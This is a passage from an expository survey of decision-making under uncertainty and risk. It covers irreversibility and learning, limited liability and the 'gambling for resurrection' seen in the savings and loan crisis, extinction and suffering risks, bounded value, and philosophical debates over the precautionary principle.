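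A later note, *A remark on R.S. Pindyck*, found a mistake in Pindyck's treatment of damage that grows with the square of the amount of pollution, but confirmed the simpler case. A more serious limitation, which he acknowledges, is the assumption that society can recover none of the policy's cost. Repealing a tax after a year is much easier than reversing an investment in filters for a power station.

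Other economists reached less definite results. Pindyck reports that in Charles Kolstad's model of a permanent pollutant, faster learning justifies lower emissions now if the policy has no unrecoverable costs. If the policy does have such costs, faster learning can justify either lower or higher emissions, which Kolstad confirmed in a simpler model in 1996. Alistair and David Ulph showed in 1997 that the prospect of learning could justify higher emissions even in a standard model of global warming. Sims writes in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty* that the costs of policy often have a larger effect than irreversible environmental damage, but re-examines that result for cases where damage becomes permanent only beyond a tipping point that society can still avoid.

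### When learning favours less caution

The dam is either built or not, and its gains and losses simply add up. Many other decisions are about how much of something to do, and people may value an extra unit less when they already have a lot. In 1980, Larry Epstein worked out how the prospect of better information affects such decisions. A little more consumption today affects future welfare, and his condition concerns how that effect changes with the probabilities people will later assign to each outcome.

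Better information does not change the average of the probabilities people may later assign to harm, but it spreads them out. A person who now puts the chance of harm at 50 percent might later put it at 40 or 60 percent with poor information, and at 10 or 90 percent with better information. If the effect of consuming more now on future welfare is a concave function of these probabilities (its graph bends downwards), spreading them out lowers the average effect, and people should consume less now. If the graph bends upwards, they should consume more. If it bends both ways, the answer depends on the particular risk. The prospect of learning therefore does not always favour the more flexible choice.

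Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, apply this condition to a substance that may turn out to be toxic. People consume it in two periods. Some of what they consume in the first period remains in the environment, and the damage is proportional to this remainder plus the second period's consumption. Researchers will report on the toxicity before the second period. The question is whether people should consume less in the first period if they expect better research.

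Two effects pull in opposite directions. Better research lets people adjust their later consumption to the actual danger, so they can expect to be better off and have less reason to save for the future. But their later consumption also becomes more variable, because it depends on what the researchers find, and this gives them a reason to hold back now. The balance depends on two features of v, the function that measures how much people value consumption:

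absolute risk aversion: A = −v″/v′

absolute prudence: P = −v‴/v″

Risk aversion (A) measures how strongly people dislike a gamble. Prudence (P) measures how much more they save when their future income becomes less certain. Gollier and colleagues show that better research justifies lower consumption now only if P is at least 2A. This condition is also enough if the risk is small, if it has only two possible outcomes, or if the utility function v belongs to a family that economists often use. For functions outside that family, there is always some risk for which better information justifies less caution.

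The condition is strict. In a common model where people's attitude to a gamble depends only on the share of their consumption at stake, the condition holds only if relative risk aversion, the usual measure of that attitude, is at most 1. People with a value of 1 are indifferent between keeping what they have and taking an even chance of doubling or halving it. People who would refuse this gamble seem more cautious, yet they should consume more of the suspect substance now if they expect better research. Gollier and colleagues report that estimates of relative risk aversion range from 0.1 to 100.

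Their calculations also add an irreversibility constraint, which prevents people from removing the substance faster than it decays. They compare research that reveals nothing with research that either raises the probability of one outcome from 50 to 70 percent or lowers it to 30. When relative risk aversion is 0.5, the more informative research reduces first-period consumption from 10 to 4 without the constraint and to less than 2 with it. When relative risk aversion is 2, the two effects conflict, and better information sometimes reduces consumption and sometimes increases it. In a later chapter, Gollier and Treich conclude that the advice to preserve flexibility under uncertainty has a weak economic basis, because other effects can outweigh the value of flexibility.

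*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* is more favourable to Arrow, Fisher and Henry. Its mathematical and numerical results suggest that their effect holds more widely than economists had recognised, although it fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another. The effect holds whenever information is worth more to people who have kept more options open. The dam meets that condition, because a report on its consequences is worth 15 to a builder who has waited and nothing to one who has already built it.

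## Outcomes that cannot get worse, and having nothing to lose (from 1976)

Waiting helps the builder of the dam because she can take the later gain and avoid the later loss. People with nothing left to lose have the same advantage without waiting or learning anything, because a random disturbance can only improve their position or leave it unchanged. The reverse is true for people whose position is already as good as it can be.

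### Noise near a floor or a ceiling

Suppose value is measured on a scale from 0 to 100, and an act is equally likely to raise or lower the current value by 20. A result below 0 counts as 0, and a result above 100 counts as 100.

| Starting position | After +20 | After −20 | Average | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 80 | 90 | −10 |
| 95 | 100 | 75 | 87.5 | −7.5 |
| 50 | 70 | 30 | 50 | 0 |
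| 5 | 25 | 0 | 12.5 | +7.5 |
| 0 | 20 | 0 | 10 | +10 |

Between 20 and 80, the possible gain and loss cancel out, as the white-noise argument requires. At a distance d of less than 20 from the floor, the loss shrinks from 20 to d, so the average rises by (20 − d)/2. At the same distance from the ceiling, the gain shrinks instead, and the average falls by the same amount. Larger disturbances reach the limits from further away. For example, starting from 60, an even chance of +60 or −60 leads to 100 or 0, which lowers the average to 50.

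Limits can also change how two acts compare when both face the same noise. Without noise, an act that leads to 95 beats one that leads to 80 by 15. If both then face an even chance of +20 or −20, their averages are 87.5 and 80, because the first cannot rise above 100, and the advantage shrinks to 7.5. Symmetry between acts therefore requires that a disturbance change the value by the same amount whichever act one chooses. Near a limit it may not, even if it is equally likely under both acts.

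The average rises from 0 to 10 only if it is possible to recover from zero. If zero is an absorbing state, such as death, a later +20 has no effect and the average stays at zero.

### Limited liability

Company law creates a floor of this kind. When a company fails, its shareholders lose what they paid for their shares, but its creditors usually cannot take the shareholders' homes or savings. Jensen and Meckling (1976) point out in *Agency costs and the theory of the firm* that limited liability shifts the basic risk to the creditors rather than removing it.

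Jensen and Meckling say that nobody would lend $100 million to a firm whose owner had invested only $10,000 of his own. The owner would have a strong incentive to choose projects with very high payoffs and very little chance of success, because he would keep most of the gains and the creditors would bear most of the losses. Jensen and Meckling compare him to someone playing poker with borrowed money who can lose only a very small stake of his own.

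Suppose a firm owes 100 and holds 90. If it closes today, the creditors get 90 and the owners get nothing. The owners can instead stake the 90 on a gamble with equal chances of leaving the firm with 130 or 30.

| | Close today | Gamble succeeds | Gamble fails | Average of the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creditors | 90 | 100 | 30 | 65 |
| Owners | 0 | 30 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 90 | 130 | 30 | 80 |

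The gamble loses 10 on average, but the owners gain 15 because the creditors lose 25. The owners would already receive nothing, so failure costs them nothing, even though the firm as a whole still has 90 to lose. The creditors have little to gain because they can never receive more than the 100 they are owed.

The owners of a richer firm would turn down the same gamble. If the firm held 190, a gain of 40 or a loss of 60 would reduce their share from 90 to an average of 80, while the creditors would get their 100 either way. But the gamble can still appeal to the owners of a solvent firm. With 120 in assets, their share is 20, and the gamble gives them 60 or nothing, for an average of 30. In this example the owners prefer to gamble whenever the firm holds between 60 and 140, so having little to lose can be enough to make them gamble.

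Owners can profit even from a gamble that leaves the firm's total value unchanged. In Jensen and Meckling's model, a firm chooses between two investments with the same expected payoff and the same market value, one of them riskier. An owner without debts has no reason to prefer either. But if he sells bonds on a promise to make the safer investment and then makes the riskier one, he transfers wealth from the bondholders to himself. Creditors who expect this can monitor him or charge more interest, and Jensen and Meckling give these costs as one reason few large firms rely almost entirely on debt.

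### Gambling for resurrection

In the American savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, most creditors had little reason to do either. Savings and loan associations, or thrifts, took short-term deposits and made long-term home loans at fixed rates. The federal government insured deposits of up to $100,000, so depositors did not need to ask what a thrift did with their money. When interest rates rose sharply around 1980, many thrifts had to pay depositors more than they earned on their old loans. In 1981, 85 percent of the roughly 3,750 federally insured thrifts lost money, according to Romer and Weingast's *Political Foundations of the Thrift Debacle* (1991).

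*The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*, a history by the FDIC, which insures American bank deposits, reports that 415 thrifts with $220 billion in assets were insolvent at the end of 1982. A national commission later estimated that closing them in early 1983 would have cost about $25 billion, four times what the thrifts' insurance fund held. The government instead lowered thrifts' capital requirements, let them make a wider range of investments and allowed most of the insolvent ones to stay open. The crisis eventually cost about $160 billion.

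Romer and Weingast argue that much of the increase came from "gambling for resurrection". The owners of an insolvent thrift had "little or nothing to lose" from a risky investment, because the insurance fund, and ultimately taxpayers, would cover the extra loss if it failed. If the investment succeeded, the thrift might become solvent again and the owners would keep the profit.

The industry's growth fits this account. The FDIC reports that thrifts' assets grew by 56 percent from the end of 1982 to the end of 1985, more than twice as fast as those of banks. Fast-growing thrifts attracted deposits by paying above-market interest. Home loans and other mortgages fell from 78 percent of the industry's assets in 1981 to 56 percent in 1986. Some of the money went into casinos, ski resorts and windmill farms, but the FDIC thinks that high-risk loans to property developers were probably the main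 cause of failures after 1982. The increase from $25 billion to $160 billion cannot all be attributed to gambling, because it also includes losses from fraud and from the collapse of property markets in the Southwest.

Regulators could have stopped the gambling by closing the insolvent thrifts. Romer and Weingast blame Congress for preventing this, and see it as ordinary politics, with members protecting thrifts and borrowers in their districts. In 1985 the chief thrift regulator told Congress that the insurance fund needed another $14 billion to $15 billion. By the time Congress acted, nearly two years later, the estimated size of the problem was $50 billion, and the new law provided $10.8 billion.

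### Whether people with little to lose really gamble

Industry-wide growth figures do not show which thrifts gambled. DeGennaro, Lang and Thomson (1991), in *Troubled Savings and Loan Institutions*, followed the 300 largest thrifts that had too little capital at the end of 1979. Ten years later, 13 percent had recovered, 55 percent had failed or merged, and the rest were still operating with less capital than the 1979 rules required. The thrifts that recovered behaved much like the others in the early 1980s, but in the middle of the decade they reduced their risks while the others grew quickly and took more risk.

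This is evidence against the survivors having taken the same gambles and been luckier. It also suggests that having little to lose does not force anyone to gamble. But recovery may have led to caution rather than the reverse, since a thrift that had already begun to recover had more to lose. DeGennaro and colleagues also cite Brewer's study of thrifts' share prices. When already risky thrifts adopted still riskier strategies, their shares earned higher returns than those of safer thrifts that did the same. One would expect this if the owners of weak thrifts could pass their losses to the insurer.

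Owners can also exploit a floor without gambling. Akerlof and Romer (Paul Romer, not Weingast's co-author Thomas) gave a different explanation of the crisis in *Looting*. As Brainard and Perry (1993) summarise it, owners can have an incentive to "go broke for profit", taking money out for themselves while they destroy the firm's net worth. In the example of the firm that holds 90, a looter pays himself out of the 90, so unlike a gambler hoping for 130, he doesn't need any investment to succeed. DeGennaro and colleagues found no evidence that managers of unsuccessful thrifts took more perks than others. That counts against one kind of self-dealing, but owners have other ways to take money out of a firm.

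Evidence on banks is less favourable to the theory. *Do Distressed Banks Really Gamble for Resurrection?* (Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz, 2019) studied banks in financial distress from 1985 to 1994 and from 2005 to 2014. On the whole, these banks became more careful. They slowed their lending, issued new shares, cut dividends and lowered the interest they paid on deposits. The pattern was similar in both periods, although the regulations were very different.

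In a later version of the paper, Ben-David and colleagues list reasons why the incentive to gamble may be weak, including regulation, managers' own interests and the value of the bank's charter, its licence to operate. An owner who would lose a valuable charter if the bank failed can still end up worse off, and so can a manager who would lose her job. Because the findings are averages, they don't rule out gambling by some banks, but they do show that a firm in trouble may have more to lose than appears on its balance sheet.

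In all these cases, the owners' losses were limited, and other people bore the rest. Anyone who says that things cannot get worse therefore needs to say for whom. A dying patient who tries an untested drug may be right to gamble if she alone bears the consequences and the drug could not cause a worse death than the one she expects.

### Unlimited losses and worst outcomes

If all values are finite, a catastrophe cannot be both an unlimited loss and the worst possible outcome on the same scale, though people who argue for caution sometimes describe it as both. If the present position has value v and the worst outcome has value m, the largest possible loss is v − m, which is finite. If losses are unlimited, there is no worst outcome. A hell with a value of minus infinity would fit both descriptions, but it would bring back the undefined sums of Pascal's wager.

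One could reconcile the descriptions by saying that extinction has a value of zero, that nothing is worse, and that the future it would prevent could be good without limit. The loss then seems unlimited because of what humanity would miss. But this is a claim about how good outcomes can get, and a very high upper limit can favour gambling.

Suppose the future has an expected value of 1,000 and extinction has a value of zero, so extinction would be a loss of 1,000. If the best attainable future is worth 1,200, the largest possible gain is 200, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of that loss together with a one-in-a-thousand chance of that gain changes the expected value by −1 + 0.2 = −0.8. If the best attainable future is worth 10,000, the same chances change it by −1 + 9 = +8. Anyone who argues for caution on the assumption that extinction is the worst possible outcome therefore has to show that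 humanity's prospects are already fairly close to the best it could achieve, or that disaster is more likely than an equally extraordinary success.

### Whether extinction is the worst outcome

Extinction may not be the worst possible outcome. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters involving suffering*, asks readers to imagine a world that contains only torment, cruelty and slaughter, on a scale far larger than anything that has happened on Earth. If an empty world has a value of zero, this world's value is far below zero. Philosophers call the possibility of such futures "risks of astronomical suffering", or s-risks. The term also covers less extreme worlds, including those where many people live well while vast numbers suffer severely.

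This matters to someone who follows maximin, the rule of choosing the act whose worst outcome is least bad, because she has to know which outcome is worst. It also weakens the argument that people facing extinction have nothing to lose. If extinction were otherwise certain and nothing were worse, any measure with some chance of success would be worth trying. But people would have to weigh the chance of rescue against the risk of astronomical suffering if the measure could lead to that too.

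The size of the risk is disputed. *Non-Negligible*, a page from the Center for Reducing Suffering, an advocacy group with which Knutsson is affiliated, gives several reasons to think the risk is too large to ignore. Such suffering could arise in many separate ways, including factory farming on a cosmic scale, permanent tyranny and the mistreatment of artificial minds. The causes are familiar from history, since people have inflicted suffering deliberately, caused it as a by-product of other aims and failed to prevent it in nature. New technology could add further causes, and a larger population could contain more victims.

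These arguments support giving the risk some weight, but they do not show how much. If ten independent dangers each have a probability of one in a million, the probability that at least one occurs is still only about one in 100,000. A larger population could also contain more happiness, so its size alone does not show that the future will be bad on balance.

A simple formula separates the questions. Suppose that if humanity survives, it has a probability g of a very good future worth 100 and a probability b of a very bad one worth −100k, and that any other future is worth zero. The number k measures how much worse the bad future is than the good one is good. Preventing extinction is then worth

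100 × (g − kb)

If g is 30 percent and b is 3 percent, this comes to 27 when k is 1, zero when k is 10, and −30 when k is 20. These probabilities are illustrative, but they show that someone can think a good future is much more likely than a bad one and still doubt that survival is good in expectation.

### Whether the worst suffering outweighs the greatest happiness

Several views would make k greater than 1, or have a similar effect on decisions. One is that harms deserve extra weight. Knutsson cites Christian Munthe's theory that bad results count for more than good ones in decisions that impose risk. Knutsson also argues that it is especially wrong to expose people to a risk of great harm, without their consent, for somebody else's "pure benefit", meaning a benefit that does not reduce anything bad.

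Knutsson gives the example of a driver who speeds through a town, slightly increasing the danger to pedestrians. This seems right if she is taking an injured person to hospital to prevent a lifetime of pain, but wrong if her only purpose is to make someone's pleasure more intense. He gives the happiness of a newly created person as another candidate for a pure benefit. He concludes that efforts to prevent extinction and create good lives should generally be limited to those that also reduce, or at least do not increase, the risk of severe suffering on a large scale.

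The example supports a limit on imposing risks more clearly than a claim about value. The pedestrians have not consented and would gain nothing, much like the creditors of a firm whose owners gamble. Someone who thinks pleasure and pain are equally important could object to the driver for those reasons alone. The two journeys also differ because preventing a lifetime of pain is a much larger benefit than briefly increasing a pleasure.

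A more radical view is that positive value does not exist, so a life can at best be free of anything bad. Knutsson doubts that positive value exists but does not rest his analysis on this view. If it is correct, the highest possible value is zero, and an empty world already has it. Extinction would then lead to the best possible state, although dying out could involve terrible suffering. People who think that joy or love makes a life better than no life will reject this view.

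Many people hold a more moderate view, based on experience, that the worst pain is worse than the greatest pleasure is good. In a 2012 blog post, Carl Shulman asked whether pain and pleasure are equally "energy-efficient", meaning whether the same resources could produce as much of one as of the other. Natural selection could explain an imbalance in animals. A single injury can end an animal's chances of having young, whereas a single meal or mating rarely adds as much, so intense pain may have been more useful than equally intense pleasure. This explanation is about evolved brains, so it gives no reason to expect the same imbalance in minds designed to be happy. The limits could still be unequal, though, and nobody knows how to measure the greatest possible pleasure against the greatest possible pain.

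Even if the two limits are equally far from zero, the probabilities may differ. People usually try to be happy and to avoid suffering, which is a reason to expect g to be larger than b. But factory farming is a reason to doubt this, because it causes enormous suffering that hardly anyone wants for its own sake.

### Value with a limit at both ends

Even if extinction is not the worst possible outcome, there may still be a limit to how bad outcomes can get. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, examines the view that value has both an upper and a lower limit. Standard versions of expected utility theory imply such limits, and many people find them attractive because they prevent tiny chances of enormous outcomes from dominating every decision.

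On the scale from 0 to 100, changes in value stopped abruptly at each end. In Kosonen's discussion, they can instead shrink gradually as the total amount of happiness or suffering grows. Another unhappy life can then always make things slightly worse, so there need not be a worst outcome, but the total loss stays within a limit. The effect on gambling is similar. Near the ceiling, a further gain in well-being adds less value than an equal loss takes away, so the theory favours caution. Near the floor, a further loss takes away less value than an equal gain adds, so it favours taking risks.

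This has disturbing results when the lives at stake are other people's. Kosonen takes a case from Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas in which someone chooses between two prospects that depend on a coin toss. In the first, heads leads to many unhappy lives and tails gives one person a lollipop. In the second, heads leads to far more unhappy lives and tails gives two people lollipops. Suppose the floor is −100 and the smaller number of unhappy lives has a value of −99.999. Adding more unhappy lives, however many, then lowers the value by less than 0.001. If a second lollipop adds 0.002, the theory recommends the second prospect. Kosonen calls this ethically untenable, and most people would agree that the extra victims' suffering matters as much as it would if they were the only victims.

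The position on the scale can also depend on facts that seem irrelevant. In another of Kosonen's cases, one option creates many happy lives if humanity's past was great, which is likely. The other creates a few happy lives if the past was mediocre, which is unlikely. Otherwise, each option does nothing. If a great past has already brought the world close to the upper limit, the many happy lives add almost no value, and the theory can rank the second option higher.

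A person and the world may also be near opposite limits of value. Kosonen describes a woman named Alice who is very unhappy in a world that is very happy overall. She can take an even chance of becoming better or worse off by the same amount, and nobody else is affected. If value has limits for Alice as well as for the world, the gamble is good for her because she is near her lower limit. But the world is near its upper limit, so according to the theory the gamble makes the world worse in expectation. The theory therefore implies that the gamble should be rejected, even though it is better for Alice and no worse for anybody else. If Alice is happy in a miserable world, the theory implies that she should take a gamble that is bad for her.

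Kosonen proves that some conflict of this kind is unavoidable if the value of total well-being has both an upper and a lower limit, whatever attitude to risk is right for each individual. Limiting the value of each person's well-being and adding up the results could avoid the conflict. But if there can be any number of people, the sum has no limit, so the world can again be arbitrarily bad.

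## Precautionary rules and the objection that they forbid everything (from 1992)

Most of the calculations so far start from known probabilities. Regulators deciding on a new chemical or crop often have no probabilities that experts agree on, but many treaties require them to take precautions anyway. The best-known wording is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under it, states facing threats of "serious or irreversible damage" must not treat a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. The preamble to the Convention on Biological Diversity has a similar sentence about the loss of biodiversity, quoted on the convention's *Precautionary Approach* page.

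The idea is older than the Rio conference. Sunstein (2002), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, traces it to German environmental policy of the mid-1970s. The countries around the North Sea adopted a version in 1987 to control pollution. Part of its appeal comes from past failures. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of asbestos, which regulators tolerated because nobody had proved that it caused lung disease. By the time scientists had established this, it was often too late to prevent severe harm.

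Principle 15 rules out one excuse for doing nothing, but does not require anyone to act. Turner and Hartzell point out in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (2004) that a polluter who takes no precautions complies with it as long as he does not cite scientific uncertainty as his reason. In 1998, a group of environmentalists who met at Wingspread in Wisconsin issued a stronger statement. It calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity threatens human health or the environment, even if science has not fully established cause and effect, and places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

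### Manson's analysis and his objection

In *Formulating the Precautionary Principle* (2002), the philosopher Neil Manson found that these rules share a structure. Each has a damage condition, which specifies the kind of harm, and a knowledge condition, which specifies how much evidence must connect the activity with that harm. If an activity meets both conditions, the rule prescribes a remedy, such as a ban, a regulation or research into alternatives.

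| Rule | Damage condition | Knowledge condition | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio Principle 15 | Serious or irreversible damage | A threat, without full scientific certainty | Cost-effective measures, without delay |
| Wingspread statement | Any harm to health or the environment | A threat, with cause and effect not fully established | Precautionary measures of some kind |
| Manson's "catastrophe principle" | A catastrophe | Mere possibility | The proposed precaution, such as a ban |

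Manson objects to the catastrophe principle. If the mere possibility of a catastrophe justifies a ban, the mere possibility that the ban will cause one justifies lifting it. For example, burning fossil fuels might eventually make the planet uninhabitable. But sharply cutting their use might cause a worldwide economic collapse, which might lead to a nuclear war and a nuclear winter that nobody survives. Nobody can prove that either outcome is impossible, so the principle forbids both burning the fuels and sharply cutting their use. The objection has the same form as the reply to Pascal's wager that a god who rewards unbelief is also possible.

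The objection works better against the catastrophe principle than against Pascal's wager, which multiplies each prize by its probability. The catastrophe principle ignores probabilities, so Manson can counter it with any catastrophe that the precaution might cause, however unlikely. But because his argument doesn't compare the probabilities of the two catastrophes, it doesn't show that the risks cancel out. Someone who thinks climate change is far more likely than a cut in emissions to end in disaster can accept everything he says about the catastrophe principle and still favour the cut.

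### Risks on all sides

Sunstein makes the objection without relying on far-fetched stories. He argues that a strong precautionary principle is "literally paralyzing" because, in the cases that matter, every option, including doing nothing, creates a risk to health or the environment. Strict testing keeps dangerous drugs off the market, but also keeps effective ones from patients who need them. Closing nuclear power stations removes the risk of a meltdown, but if coal replaces them, air pollution and greenhouse gases increase. Turner and Hartzell describe a similar conflict over genetically modified crops, which some people fear will damage the environment and others hope will reduce hunger.

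According to Sunstein, people think the principle gives guidance because they notice only some of these risks. They dislike a loss from their present position more than they value an equal gain, so they overlook the benefits that a ban would prevent. They tend to think nature is harmless and new technology is dangerous. They worry more about dangers that come easily to mind, such as plane crashes, than about those that don't, such as heat waves. They may also focus on how bad an outcome would be and forget how unlikely it is, or overlook the side effects of regulation.

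These tendencies may explain why people see a risk on only one side of a choice, but the risks on the two sides can still be very unequal. In its post *Wall Street Journal Editorial Revives the Sport of Precaution Bashing*, the Center for Progressive Reform, an American advocacy group, objects to treating the risks of every choice as equivalent. Its example is saving energy so that some offshore oil wells become unnecessary. The group sees a risk of catastrophic and irreversible harm in drilling those wells and no appreciable risk in saving the energy. Sunstein could accept this example, since he recommends comparing all the risks of a decision. But that comparison requires some judgement of how likely and how large each risk is, and "better safe than sorry" alone provides no way to make it.

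### Maximin and its ties

Maximin appears to avoid this difficulty because it compares only worst outcomes and uses no probabilities. Suppose a regulator can permit or ban a new chemical. Permitting it yields a gain of 100 if it is harmless and a loss of 1,000 if it is toxic, while a ban changes nothing. The worst outcome is −1,000 if the regulator permits it and 0 if the regulator bans it, so maximin favours the ban whether the probability of toxicity is one in two or one in a billion.

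Now add the possibility that the chemical is harmless and would turn out to be the only treatment for a future epidemic.

| | Harmless | Toxic | Harmless and needed in an epidemic | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permit | 100 | −1,000 | 100 | −1,000 |
| Ban | 0 | 0 | −1,000 | −1,000 |

Maximin ranks the two acts equal because their worst outcomes are equally bad. It does so even if the probability of toxicity is 10 percent and that of the epidemic is one in a million. The expected value of permitting the chemical is then about −10 and that of the ban is −0.001, so anyone who used the probabilities would choose the ban. If the loss from the epidemic were 1,001 instead of 1,000, maximin would rank permitting the chemical above the ban, because of a difference of 1 in an outcome that will almost certainly never happen.

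Some theorists break such ties by comparing the second-worst outcomes. In the table, permitting the chemical then ranks above the ban, 100 to 0, although it is 100,000 times more likely to end in disaster.

Maximin often produces ties when there is a worst possible outcome, because people can imagine how almost any act could lead to it. If losses are unlimited, maximin also fails, because acts then have no worst outcomes to compare.

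A plausibility threshold would help. If the regulator ignores every possibility less likely than one in 10,000, the epidemic is removed from the table and maximin favours the ban again. But she then needs at least a rough idea of the probabilities to decide what to ignore. Turner and Hartzell add that the threshold must not be too high. The more evidence a rule requires before it treats something as a threat, the less it applies to the uncertain cases people wanted it for.

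Another repair is to choose the act with the lowest probability of catastrophe. This also favours the ban in the table, but it would sacrifice even a very large benefit for the slightest reduction in that probability. The philosopher Martin Peterson argued in 2006 that such a rule contradicts other reasonable requirements for rational choice, including one that allows people to trade the risk of catastrophe against other outcomes. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, rejects several of Peterson's premises. A defender of the rule may deny, for instance, that catastrophes and ordinary losses belong on a common scale. The rule is then consistent, but the regulator would still have to ban a valuable medicine to reduce the chance of a catastrophe from two in a billion to one in a billion.

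*The precautionary principle*, an article on public decision-making, treats the principle as advice about how to set up a decision rather than as a rule for making it. The advice is to compare each act with the feasible alternatives and include every potential outcome, even those that are scientifically uncertain. On this reading the principle forbids nothing, so neither Manson's objection nor Sunstein's applies. The regulator would add the epidemic to the table and then choose by some other rule.

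### Gardiner's conditions for using maximin

Stephen Gardiner's *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) defends maximin for decisions that meet three conditions, which he takes from the political philosopher John Rawls. The people deciding must lack reliable probabilities, or have good reason to give little weight to the ones they have. They must care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin would secure for them. The alternatives must have outcomes they could not accept. Gardiner adds that the outcomes considered must be realistic, to exclude stories such as a cut in emissions leading to a nuclear winter.

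The condition about gains contains most of the asymmetry argument, because it describes people who are near the top of their scale of value. In the chemical case, the guaranteed minimum is the status quo, as long as the epidemic is not a realistic possibility. Whether the regulator should care about the extra 100 depends on what the 100 represents. A slightly better hair dye might satisfy the condition, but a treatment for a common disease would not.

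However, this condition also leaves maximin with less to do. Let g be the gain from permitting a harmless chemical, L the loss from a toxic one and p the probability that it is toxic. Permitting it has the higher expected value only if

p < g / (g + L)

If g is 1 and L is 1,000, expected value favours allowing the chemical only when p is less than about one in a thousand. Above that level, expected value and maximin both favour the ban, and the regulator does not need an exact probability to see this. The two rules can disagree only about less likely dangers. If the chance of harm is one in 5,000, for example, maximin forbids the chemical only if that chance counts as realistic. Gardiner therefore has to explain how people without reliable probabilities can tell which outcomes are realistic. In practice they may ask whether scientists know of a mechanism that could produce the outcome.

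Gardiner's conditions restrict the rule, which avoids the paralysis Sunstein describes. If banning and permitting an activity could both realistically end in disaster, no option guarantees an acceptable outcome, so the principle does not apply. This limit is reasonable, but it excludes many of Sunstein's examples.

Gardiner also claims that his principle matches people's intuitions about clear cases of precaution, including the main environmental ones, and that it lies between the weak and strong versions. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes both claims. It describes several precautionary practices in navigation, argues that together they fit those intuitions better than his principle does, and denies that they can be ranked by strength. For example, a navigator may keep a wide margin from the rocks, take a second bearing and carry a spare compass. None of these is a stronger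 version of another, and none requires comparing the worst outcomes of every possible course.

### Giving extra weight to bad outcomes

Lara Buchak proposes a less extreme alternative to maximin in *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023). She considers two reasons for concentrating on the worst case: ambiguity aversion, which is a dislike of acting on unknown probabilities, and risk avoidance, which means giving more weight to a gamble's worse outcomes even when their probabilities are known. She argues that risk avoidance is the better foundation for precaution, and that both can support rules that give more weight to bad outcomes without ignoring the others.

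Her general theory of risk starts with the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on the probability of getting at least that much. A risk-avoidant person might use the square of the probability. Suppose that an act has a 1 percent chance of losing 1,000, a 1 percent chance of gaining 1,000 and otherwise changes nothing. Its expected value is zero, but its risk-weighted value is

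−1,000 + 0.99² × 1,000 + 0.01² × 1,000 = −19.8

For this person, a gain and a loss of the same size and probability do not cancel out, because the chance of the loss takes away 19.9 and the chance of the gain adds only 0.1. If the white-noise argument relies on symmetry between good and bad, it therefore depends on a neutral attitude to risk.

The theory also avoids maximin's ties. In the table for the chemical, the ban has a risk-weighted value of −0.002 and permitting the chemical has one of −109. If the probability of toxicity falls from 10 to 6 percent, the expected value of permitting it rises to 34, but its risk-weighted value is still about −28, so a risk-avoidant regulator would still ban it, though she would permit it at some lower probability. Unlike maximin, the theory requires probabilities, or at least a range of them. It also requires a decision about how much extra weight to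 give bad outcomes, and people who accept expected value will say none.

### Sunstein's two narrower principles

Although Sunstein rejects a general precautionary principle, he defends two narrower ones in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006).

The first covers irreversible harm. When regulators do not know how large or how likely such a harm is, they should pay for an "option" to prevent it later. For example, a country that approves a modified crop could keep a store of unmodified seed in case it has to reverse the decision. This is the reasoning behind quasi-option value, so the principle helps only if regulators can expect to learn something in time. They also have to limit how much they will pay for the option.

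The principle also needs a definition of irreversible harm. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, notes that time runs in one direction, so any loss is irreversible in a sense. If that were enough, the principle would apply to every decision and again lead to paralysis. He distinguishes the loss of flexibility, which economists can include in an ordinary calculation, from the loss of something distinctive and irreplaceable, such as a species. Someone who wants to protect a species because it is irreplaceable need not expect new information, but must explain why its loss matters more than what people would give up to save it.

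Sunstein's second principle recommends special precautions against the worst case when an outcome could be catastrophic. He gives three reasons. People sometimes underestimate how much a small chance of an enormous loss lowers expected value. Politicians may put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits only in the distant future. And regulators sometimes cannot assign probabilities at all.

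The first two grounds justify precaution as a way to correct mistakes, so a government that calculated expected value properly and acted on the result would need no further rule. Only the lack of probabilities requires a different way of deciding. If the government then uses maximin, it faces the same ties as before whenever the precaution could also end in catastrophe. Nassim Taleb and colleagues later proposed a narrower rule that applies only to risks of global ruin.

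### Steel's test of consistency

Daniel Steel answers Manson more directly in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014). He requires precaution to be proportional, by which he means consistent and efficient. A version of the principle is consistent if it does not also forbid the precaution it recommends. Efficiency means choosing the cheaper of two precautions that give the same protection.

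The catastrophe principle fails the test of consistency because it both recommends and forbids a cut in emissions. Steel responds by adjusting the knowledge condition. Scientists can describe a plausible mechanism by which greenhouse gases would cause severe harm, whereas the route from a carbon tax to a nuclear winter is speculative. A rule that requires a scientifically plausible mechanism therefore supports the tax without also forbidding it. This argument relies on a difference in the evidence for the two dangers, so Steel does not need to claim that one catastrophe would be worse than the other.

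Consistency is a weaker guide when there is good evidence on both sides. Suppose that a pesticide has a 1 percent chance of causing 1,000 deaths, and that banning it has a 0.5 percent chance of causing 10,000 deaths from malaria. A rule against any act with at least a 1 percent chance of 1,000 deaths forbids the pesticide and allows the ban. A rule against any act with at least a 0.5 percent chance of 10,000 deaths does the reverse, yet both rules are consistent. The expected number of deaths is 10 with the pesticide and 50 with the ban, which favours the pesticide, but Steel's test does not require that calculation.

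Munthe (2019) objects in *The Black Hole Challenge* that efficiency does not settle the matter either, because it is a standard for achieving a given level of precaution at the lowest cost, not for choosing the level.

### Munthe and the price of precaution

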